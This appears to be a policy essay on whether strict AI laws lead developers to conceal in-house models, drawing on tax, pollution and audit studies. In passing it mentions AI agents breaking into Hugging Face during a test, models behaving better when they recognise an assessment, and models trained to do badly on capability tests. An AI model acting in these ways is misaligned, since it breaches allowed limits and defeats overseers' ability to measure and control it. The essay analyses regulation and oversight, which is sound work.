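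California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so they require public transparency reports only when a model is released. For in-house use, both laws require a large developer to explain in its published framework how it manages the risks, including the risk that a model will get around the firm's oversight. The firm must also review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

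Neither law defines "extensively". As Kwon and Casper point out, the word could refer to how long the firm has used the model, how much it uses it, or how far its work depends on the results. If 50 engineers used a new model to write training code for its successor, a cautious firm would probably call this extensive use. A reluctant firm could call it development, and might then have no assessment to summarise for the state, even though it had hidden nothing.

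Regulators can lose track of a firm's systems even when the firm accepts that the rules cover it, because assessments happen at fixed times while in-house models keep changing. Customers want a stable version of a product, but a firm's own staff can retrain a model on company code, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants. In Kwon and Casper's example, a firm assesses a system in January and modifies it every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the firm has nothing new to disclose if its own criteria treat each change as minor. Officials might not learn of the changes until the next quarterly summary.

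The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to events, such as giving a model new tools. But the provider judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. A company may also come to rely on an experiment gradually, rather than on a particular day.

These gaps come from reading the legal texts, which don't show whether firms have used them. In-house use before release is normal. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release in March 2023, well before any of these laws existed. Stricter duties on release would give firms a reason to prolong such periods, but officials would be unable to see some in-house use under any rule of this kind.

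### Whether the EU AI Act reaches in-house models

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary that Kwon and Casper draw on, argues in detail that the EU's law is not limited to released products. The argument is easiest to make for AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A system is roughly a model plus the software that makes it usable.

| Provision | What it covers or excludes | Bearing on in-house use |
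|---|---|---|
| Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(11) | Covers providers "putting into service" a system, including "for own use in the Union" | Appears to cover a developer that gives its own staff in the EU a system to work with |
| Articles 2(1)(a), 3(9) and 3(10) | Covers supply for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge | May cover use in the developer's own business, since another EU law defines the phrase that way |
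| Article 2(1)(b) | Covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems | Could cover a developer there as a user of its own system |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Covers firms outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU | Could reach a system that runs entirely abroad |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development | A narrow exception, which in Kwon and Casper's view doesn't cover work on commercial models |
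| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service | Arguably stops applying once staff use the system for real work |

The argument is harder to make for general-purpose models, which have their own duties. Article 2(1)(a) covers these models only when a provider places them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds its model into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally need a model to have tools and access to company infrastructure, so most models in real use would qualify.

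However, under the same recital, the duties should not apply to a provider's own model in "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lot therefore depends on whether using a model to build its successor is essential to the successor. A developer would probably struggle to deny this if the model wrote most of the code, but the link would be weaker if the model only helped the finance department. A recital also carries less legal weight than an article.

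Zhang Ying reads the Act more narrowly in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Commission's August requests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang concludes that the duties to document models, test them and report serious incidents all depend on a release, which leaves a structural gap for models that a firm never intends to sell.

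The two readings differ mainly over models that staff already use for real work, since Pistillo also thinks that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act. OpenAI was testing its unreleased prototype when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incident is a hard case on either reading. Under Article 2(8), testing in real-world conditions is not excluded from the Act, but OpenAI had not meant its test to reach the real world. Maarten Herbosch concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A released model took part alongside the prototype, and an attack by a prototype alone could be harder to bring within the Act.

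Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The advice is sensible, but Pistillo accepts that the question remains open. Legislators could have settled it when they amended the Act in the summer of 2026, but they left the wording of these provisions on internal use unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

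The broader reading seems better for systems that do real work. Even under that reading, an American lab may be able to avoid the Act by withholding a model from its European staff. The Act might still apply if code that the model wrote counts as output used in the EU.

Heavy penalties may help officials when a rule's scope is this uncertain. A firm that relies on the narrow reading is lawfully avoiding the rule if that reading is right, but breaking it if a court later disagrees. A potential fine of 3% of worldwide turnover makes that risky, so cautious lawyers might advise reporting the model, which they would have little reason to do if the fine were small.

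### Rules that apply above a certain size

A rule can apply to a model when the number of arithmetic operations used to train it passes a fixed threshold. California's is 10^26. The total includes later rounds of training as well as the first. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. This kind of threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the total in advance and an auditor can check it, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model is dangerous.

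A threshold based on training computation works only if the most capable models also take the most computation to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives reason to doubt this. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article contains data on the company's models that AI labs rarely share. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

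The next day a pseudonymous forum user, backslashN (2026), pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan had also said many of the models used "considerably less". The user added that, according to a clarification on social media, the totals include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Another commenter noted that the statement covers "most" models, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, so Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold.

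A model below the threshold is not a frontier model under California's law, so the duties for frontier models don't apply to it. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained one model above the threshold. But officials could receive a full account of that model without learning anything about a smaller one that was nearly as capable.

This could happen through deliberate avoidance or ordinary technical progress. A developer could stop training early to stay under the threshold, accepting a slightly worse model in exchange for fewer duties. Its researchers could also find more efficient training methods, which every developer wants because computation is expensive. Suppose these methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. It would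 then fall outside the law's scope without anyone trying to avoid the law.

If developers were trimming their training runs to avoid the law, many models should fall just below 10^26 operations. Kaplan's remark that many Claude models used considerably less compute suggests a different reason. Anthropic also volunteered the information, and SB 53's duties and fines are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Technical progress is therefore a much more likely explanation, though a definite answer would require figures for individual models from several developers.

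If efficiency keeps improving, fewer of the most capable models will exceed a fixed compute threshold, whether the duties above it are strict or mild. Someone who compared the number of reported models before and after a strict law might therefore blame the law for a decline that would have happened anyway. But strictness could add to the decline, because the heavier the duties, the more a developer would gain by trimming a model that needed slightly more than 10^26 operations.

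Lowering the threshold would bring models back into scope, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would impose costs on smaller developers and could favour well-funded labs. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's statement four days later weakens that comparison, because it implies that most of the year's Claude models are at less than ten times the threshold, if they exceed it at all. Sacks could still be right about smaller companies. Any new threshold will also need lowering again as efficiency improves.

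Legislators could measure something other than computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but notes that this one doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If a law used pretraining loss to decide which models it covered, a developer could put more effort into reinforcement learning and build a more capable model that was still exempt.

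### Rules that firms apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law applies only when the software plays a predominant role in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

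Very few employers published anything at first. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from five companies in the law's early months, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. For a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

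The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may have had no such software, some may have judged that their managers made the real decisions, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group, and a result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, in which case the few published audits made the tools in use look fairer than they were.

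In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

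So part of the silence was probably non-compliance that better checks would have caught. But the 17 cases are only potential breaches, and the audit can't show how many other employers had lawfully avoided being covered. Fear of heavy penalties probably doesn't explain either group's silence, since the fine for a first violation is at most $500. An employer might worry more that an unflattering audit of its own system would help a rejected candidate sue. The case fits better with the view that firms stay hidden when rules are weak than with the view that strict rules drive them into hiding.

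AI developers have to make a similar judgement about what "extensively internally" means, and their silence is just as hard to interpret. The comparison is imperfect because hiring software is not a frontier model, and thousands of employers are harder to supervise than a few developers.

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, that normally make a system high-risk. A provider can avoid the main duties by deciding that its system poses no significant risk despite having a listed use, but the Act as adopted in 2024 required the provider to register that system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending this requirement as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the argument for the change was that registering systems that aren't high-risk would be an excessive burden.

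A later summary from Mondaq says that the final agreement reinstated the registration requirement, even for systems that providers consider exempt. The Council adopted the amendments, which include some changes to the registration rules, on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The amendments are now in force, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they postpone the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so it will be some time before anyone knows how many providers claim the exemption.

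Registration gives officials a set of claims to check, though it doesn't prevent a provider from classifying its system too leniently. Officials can also infer more from a missing registration, because a provider that relies on the exemption without registering has broken a rule. New York City could have asked employers that used hiring software but considered themselves exempt to register too. Some uncertainty remains, because a provider that thinks its system isn't on the EU's list at all has nothing to register.

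### Stricter duties and broader triggers

Stricter duties are most likely to reduce the share of systems that regulators can see when firms classify their own systems and don't have to report the result. Avoidance may then take only a memo and a manager's signature, so even a modest new duty could lead many firms to conclude that they aren't covered. If the duties depend on a computation threshold, avoidance is easy only for models near it, but better methods bring more models close to it every year. If the duties begin at release, a company that relies on subscriptions must give up sales to avoid them. Delaying a release by a few months costs much less than cancelling it, so firms are more likely to respond to stricter duties by delaying.

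Rules that apply only when a model is released might hide few models from regulators, but some of the most capable could be among them. A firm will give up sales only for a model that is very valuable in-house, such as one that speeds up its research. Losing sight of those models seems worse than losing sight of many ordinary hiring tools, at least for someone worried about catastrophic risk.

Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a system does, such as whether a company relies on it for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These triggers would target the right systems, but officials would again depend on firms to describe their own systems. A limit on the total computation a firm spends running a model would be easier to verify, though it could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Duties could also begin when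 a model shows a particular ability in tests, but that would give developers a reason to train models to do badly on those tests.

All of these measures would have drawbacks. A broad definition of deployment could burden researchers who are only experimenting and discourage useful work. More detailed reports would put trade secrets in government files, where a leak could help competitors, so officials would need secure facilities and staff who understand the reports. But Kwon and Casper argue that when developers already take precautions with their released models, applying the same precautions to comparable in-house models need not require a new system of regulation.

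Legislators could also base duties on company size. The FRONTIER Act would base its outside-verifier requirements on revenue and spending on AI development. A large developer would stay in scope even if its training methods improved, and nobody would have to decide which of its models were in "extensive" use. But the bill would miss a small lab with an unusually capable model, and such labs may become more common as training gets cheaper.

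A firm that loses its lawful way to avoid a rule may hide its system instead of complying. In the example at the start, the firm that would have paid $50 million to comply spent $30 million to avoid the rule lawfully. If a broader trigger removes that option while the penalty stays at $100 million, the firm will hide its system, because hiding costs $35 million. Officials will then have a 30% chance of discovering the system, and if they don't, they will know no more than before. With a penalty of $250 million, the cheapest way to hide costs $53 million, so the firm will comply. The heavier penalty changes the firm's choice only when the firm can't lawfully avoid the rule.

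## Whether regulators can find what firms do not report

The 30% chance of detection in that example is invented. Nobody knows the real figure for AI, and much of the disagreement about strict rules is over how high it is. Nobody has run an experiment on hidden AI models, but tax offices and pollution agencies have looked for hidden activity for decades, and researchers have found ways to measure how much those agencies miss.

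### Income that someone else has already reported

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

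Employers, banks and other third parties had already reported about 95% of these people's income to the authority. Taxpayers had failed to declare only about 0.3% of that income, compared with around 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, almost all of which people already declared.

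American figures follow the same pattern. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Americans under-report about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the IRS and withhold tax from. The rate rises to 19% for income with some outside reporting and 63% for income with little or none. People's opportunities to under-report probably explain more of this difference than their honesty does.

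For AI, the number of inspections may therefore matter less than what inspectors can check a developer's filings against. California could ask for a summary of internal risks every week instead of every quarter and still be relying only on the developer's own account.

### What random audits miss at the top

Third-party reporting covers a smaller share of what the richest people earn, and ordinary audits don't make up for it. Guyton and colleagues examined 105,167 random IRS audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. In most income groups, auditors found that people had left out 4% to 5% of their income. Among the top 0.01% of earners they found only 0.6%, which, taken at face value, would mean that the richest Americans underreported the least.

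Other records contradicted this. The IRS also audits returns that it expects to be wrong, and each year these audits, which are separate from the random programme, covered about 17% of the top 0.01%. They alone found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed, whereas the random audits implied a total below 0.05%. Auditors in the random programme had also checked the foreign-account filings of 98 people who later joined a disclosure programme for offshore money, and had flagged fewer than five of them.

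The other large gap was in private businesses whose profits count as their owners' income for tax purposes. An auditor looking at an owner's return usually didn't check whether the business had reported its income properly. When the IRS audited a small random sample of one type of these businesses, it found that about 20% of their net income was unreported.

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by extending the standard model of evasion so that taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. This is worthwhile for people with a lot of income to hide, and more so because the IRS audits them more often. Heavy concealment in the AI example works much the same way. The researchers stress that their results apply to the audit procedures of that period, and their definition of evasion includes honest mistakes.

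A leading AI developer has more in common with these taxpayers than with a Danish employee. It has a lot at stake, good lawyers and complicated operations, so a clean result from a general-purpose inspection could easily mislead officials. But the IRS has to spread its specialists over thousands of very rich households, while an AI regulator would need specialists for only a handful of companies.

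### Money that moved to other havens

If officials can get information from only some places, people may move what they are hiding to others. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, though almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested the effect with quarterly data on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the country where the depositors lived.

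Johannesen and Zucman found that a treaty between, for example, France and Switzerland reduced French residents' deposits in Swiss banks by about 11%. French deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the crackdown on tax havens began, the total value of deposits in havens was the same as before, and the least cooperative havens had gained business. The study found no sign that owners of Swiss accounts had started to declare more of their income.

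The treaties were weak, which may be why most of the money didn't move. A government could ask only about a particular taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The circular problem Kwon and Casper describe is similar, since officials have to know about a model before they can demand information about it.

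The data don't separate household deposits from company deposits, and some account holders used shell companies that obscured who owned the money, so the real response may have been larger than 11%. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that a single agreement covering all havens at once would work better than treaties signed one by one.

### Pollution on days when nobody measures it

Gaps in when regulators monitor can have the same effect as gaps in where they monitor. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar in advance. A site costs roughly $21,000 a year on that schedule, compared with $41,000 if it operates every day.

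Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit and was almost zero when its air had been good. It disappeared after a monitor shut down permanently, and Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. Together, these results are hard to explain unless people were deliberately timing pollution to avoid the monitors.

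Zou could not identify everyone who cut pollution on the monitored days, but local governments seem to have played a part. They face expensive federal requirements if a county fails the standard. Their public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, were 10% more likely on monitored days.

The EPA Office of Inspector General later confirmed the basic problem. Its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that air quality was worse on unmonitored days at about 36% of the sites that didn't operate daily. Of the sites with worse air on those days, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the EPA had counted the unmonitored pollution. The inspectors did not find deliberate cheating at any particular site. They recommended that the agency stop circulating the monitoring calendar widely and regularly compare its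 monitors' readings with other measurements, and the agency agreed.

California's quarterly summaries also come at predictable times, as do the assessments that a developer carries out before a release. A firm that wanted to look careful could cut back its riskiest in-house work around those dates. Unannounced checks would make this harder, as would a duty to keep continuous records that inspectors could read later. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a model might behave better in an assessment than in ordinary use even if its developer was honest.

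### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose certification. But auditors and factory managers told researchers that an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the results useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

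Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. A randomly chosen half came under a new system with four changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the scheme had assigned to it at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
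- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat visits.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. Such readings were 80% less likely under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

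The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate reading, made the largest cuts. The experiment did not raise the fines for polluting. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

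### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

AI has no equivalent of the Danish employer. A regulator might want to know that a large training run is taking place, what the resulting model can do, or how the firm uses it. Most outsiders who could help know only about the training run.

| Source | A large training run exists | What the model can do | How the firm uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Only that the buyer could carry one out | No | No |
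| Cloud providers | Often, if the developer rents its computing power | No | Only how much computing power it takes |
| Electricity use | Only that a big data centre is busy | No | No |
| Outside evaluators | If the developer opens its records | Yes, for models they can test | Partly, from the developer's logs |
| Employees | Yes | Usually | Yes |

With 10,000 advanced chips, a developer needs about four months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If an unfamiliar company bought that many, the seller's records would give officials a good reason to visit. The records would be much less useful for a big developer, which already has far more chips for its ordinary business and could use some of them for an unreported model. A buyer can also resell chips without the manufacturer knowing where they went.

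US export controls have tested chip tracking more than any other AI rule has. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, allegedly obtained smuggled Nvidia chips, and public accounts don't suggest that anyone noticed a discrepancy in the sales records.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know more than chip sellers do. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. A customer that kept 10,000 chips busy for four months would stand out whatever it was doing, and officials could then ask what the work was. Koonin's point that a training run can look like weather forecasting is fair for a small model.

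Chinese developers have also been able to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. This was lawful avoidance because the chips never entered the country, and it resembles depositors moving money to a haven without a treaty. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Operators can hardly comply without identifying their customers, so the rule might produce information as well as restrict supply. It is too new to know whether it works. Experience with tax treaties suggests that some customers will look for suppliers the rule doesn't cover and others will hide behind intermediaries.

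A domestic cloud provider may not be independent of the developer it reports on. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. Guyton and colleagues similarly question whether the forms on which private businesses report each owner's income from the business to the IRS count as third-party information, since an owner may control what the business reports. Requiring cloud providers to report would therefore reveal most about developers that rent from a company with no stake in their success.

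Electricity use is harder to hide than chips. If each chip and its cooling equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts, and the local utility will know about it. But meter readings don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Electricity data would be most useful under a ban on all large training runs, especially if the government had ordered particular data centres to close, because heavy use would then be suspicious in itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government could suspend one model while the developer kept running others in the same building, and electricity use might hardly change.

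So these physical traces are better for finding unknown developers than unreported models at known ones. They also become less informative as training gets more efficient, because a developer can then train a very capable model on a cluster that attracts little attention.

### Whether outside evaluators would be independent

Finding out what a model can do requires access to it. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to get that access, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give outside verifiers a legal right to it.

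However, each large developer would hire its own verifier, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Licensing verifiers wouldn't be enough to remove this conflict of interest, since Gujarat's auditors had it even though they had to be certified. Congress could borrow from the experiment and have the Commerce Department assign verifiers, fund their pay through a levy on developers, and have a government team repeat a fifth of their tests without warning.

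The gains may be smaller than in Gujarat. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and those that can would have only a few possible clients, so assigning them at random would do less to weaken their ties to those clients. AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements. If two laboratories get very different results from the same chimney, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, but two competent teams can get quite different results from the same AI model, depending on the tools they give it and how long they spend trying to bring out its abilities. A repeat test would catch a verifier who had skipped the work, but it might not catch one who had chosen the more lenient of two reasonable methods.

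Verifiers also can't test a model they don't know about. They could look for one indirectly by comparing the total computing time in a developer's records with the time its disclosed models account for. A large gap would need explaining, though failed experiments would account for some of it. Figures from chip sellers, cloud providers and utilities would show whether the developer's total was complete. This comparison seems the best use of the physical traces when the developer is already known. Inspectors would need to understand how the firm schedules its work.

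### Employees

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know that a hidden model exists, what it can do and how the firm uses it. To see how much the size of a project matters, suppose that each person who knows about a hidden model has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 30% for 36 people and 10% for ten.

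Those are the probabilities for light and heavy concealment in the earlier example, so heavy concealment could just mean running the project with a much smaller team, which would slow the work. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a small team will lose less speed, and this source of information will become weaker.

Employees don't decide independently whether to report, because they watch what happens to colleagues who speak up, and one case can change everybody's mind at once. If the chance that each person reports fell from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the 36-person project would fall from 30% to about 17%.

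California's SB 53 tries to protect employees who report on their companies. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting activities that the employee has reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or violate the Act. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

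The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who helps to train a secret model. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. California's general whistleblower law might still protect an engineer who told the government about a breach.

The last of these limits bears on the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the company confirmed on 9 October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it didn't explain what the three had done. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that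 its work required a high degree of trust.

Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, also reports their view that the company punished them for being outspoken.

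Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source of a leak to the press and write that they acted within the company's working norms at the time. They also write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They argue that if people can be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI is left "guessing where the line is".

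Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including technical details that could help an attacker, and the researchers may have broken a written policy that few people had followed closely before. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its public explanation was so vague that a cautious employee might now avoid talking to evaluators at all, which could leave outsiders knowing less.

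SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR in either case, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive a protected report, with rules on how they must handle trade secrets. So far the political response has been a request to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists.

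Strict laws could also discourage employees from coming forward. The prison sentences in the Sanders-Casar bill would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse to work on a secret model. But an engineer who had already worked on one for six months would have an equally strong reason to keep quiet, unless the law clearly protected people who came forward after taking part.

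## Whether tighter limits and heavier penalties increase concealment

The claim that fear of prison will keep engineers quiet is a prediction, as is most of what people say about strict AI rules. To test it, researchers need a rule that became stricter and an independent measure of how firms responded. No AI rule offers both yet. Environmental rules sometimes do, because outsiders can measure oil, smoke and exhaust fumes.

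Legislators can make a rule stricter by tightening the limit or banning the activity, which raises the cost of complying, or by raising the expected penalty through more inspections or heavier fines. In the simple model of a firm's choice, a firm has more reason to hide when the cost of complying rises, and usually less when the expected penalty rises. The evidence from pollution mostly fits this model.

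### Used oil

In 1998 the economist Hilary Sigman published a study of illegal oil dumping in the United States. Much of the country's used oil comes from small businesses such as car repair shops. Thirty-four states had banned its disposal, so businesses had to have it recycled or reused as fuel, which cost some of them more. The bans increased illegal dumping by an estimated 28%, according to a Hoover Institution essay on hazardous waste. The essay suggests that the bans may have caused more environmental damage than they prevented, because dumping does much more harm than lawful disposal.

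The essay also shows how tempting illegal disposal can be. New York detectives once posed as illegal dumpers and offered to take toxic waste from small businesses for $40 a barrel, when lawful disposal would have cost an average of $568. One customer asked for a payment plan, and the detectives met so much competition that they had to lower their price.

Sigman could count only the oil dumping that was reported. According to Ichinose and Yamamoto (2009), in *On the Relationship between the Provision of Waste Management Service and Illegal Dumping*, she treated the number of reported incidents as the true number multiplied by people's propensity to report them, and tried to account for each separately. They use the same method but accept that it can't remove the bias completely. If residents of states with bans were more alert to dumping, reports could have risen faster than dumping did. States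 with a serious dumping problem may also have been more likely to pass a ban.

A 28% increase can also be small in absolute terms. Suppose that businesses in one state dumped 10 of every 100 barrels before a ban. Afterwards they would dump about 13, and the share going through lawful channels, where regulators can see it, would fall from 90% to about 87%.

More enforcement reduced dumping, but only slightly. *The Sopranos redux* (Almer and Goeschl, 2015) cites Sigman's estimate that the elasticity of reported offences with respect to enforcement was −0.18, meaning that 10% more enforcement was associated with about 1.8% fewer reported offences. Raising the oil's salvage value by 10% had a larger effect, reducing dumping by 6%, according to *Used Motor Oil Disposal* by McKenzie-Mohr & Associates. If both relationships held for large changes, which is doubtful, offsetting the effect of a ban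 would take nearly four times as much enforcement or a roughly 50% increase in the oil's salvage value.

Enforcement was also sparse. The Hoover essay counts more than 100,000 small producers of hazardous waste, but only about 20,800 inspections in 1995 across small producers, large producers and treatment sites. In a San Francisco Bay Area survey, 57% of the small producers used some form of illegal waste management.

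A government could inspect every frontier AI developer many times over, so the 28% figure can't be applied to them. Used oil is a better guide to how small labs might respond to a broad ban, if training a dangerous model ever became cheap enough for them. The essay also proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on catching violators, which is to charge businesses a deposit on products that turn into hazardous waste and refund it when they document lawful disposal. For AI, a government could put a levy on large purchases of computing power and return it to buyers who account for how they used the chips. A hidden lab would forfeit the refund, but the loss would matter little to one with a very valuable model.

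### Chinese power plants

China's existing coal-fired power plants had until 1 July 2014 to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide. In most of the country the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. In "key" regions, which were more polluted and more densely populated, it fell to 50. Monitors in the chimneys recorded the concentration automatically, and the plants had to upload hourly readings to a public website.

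*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these monitor readings with measurements from a NASA satellite instrument, which plant managers could not tamper with. The monitor data covered 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016. A satellite can't tell neighbouring chimneys apart, so the comparison used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres.

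| Region | Change in the limit | Change in the plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of China | Down by half | −33 | −21 |
| Key regions | Down by seven eighths | −51 | 0 |

The changes in readings are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes, but a fall of 51 log points is a fall of about 40%.

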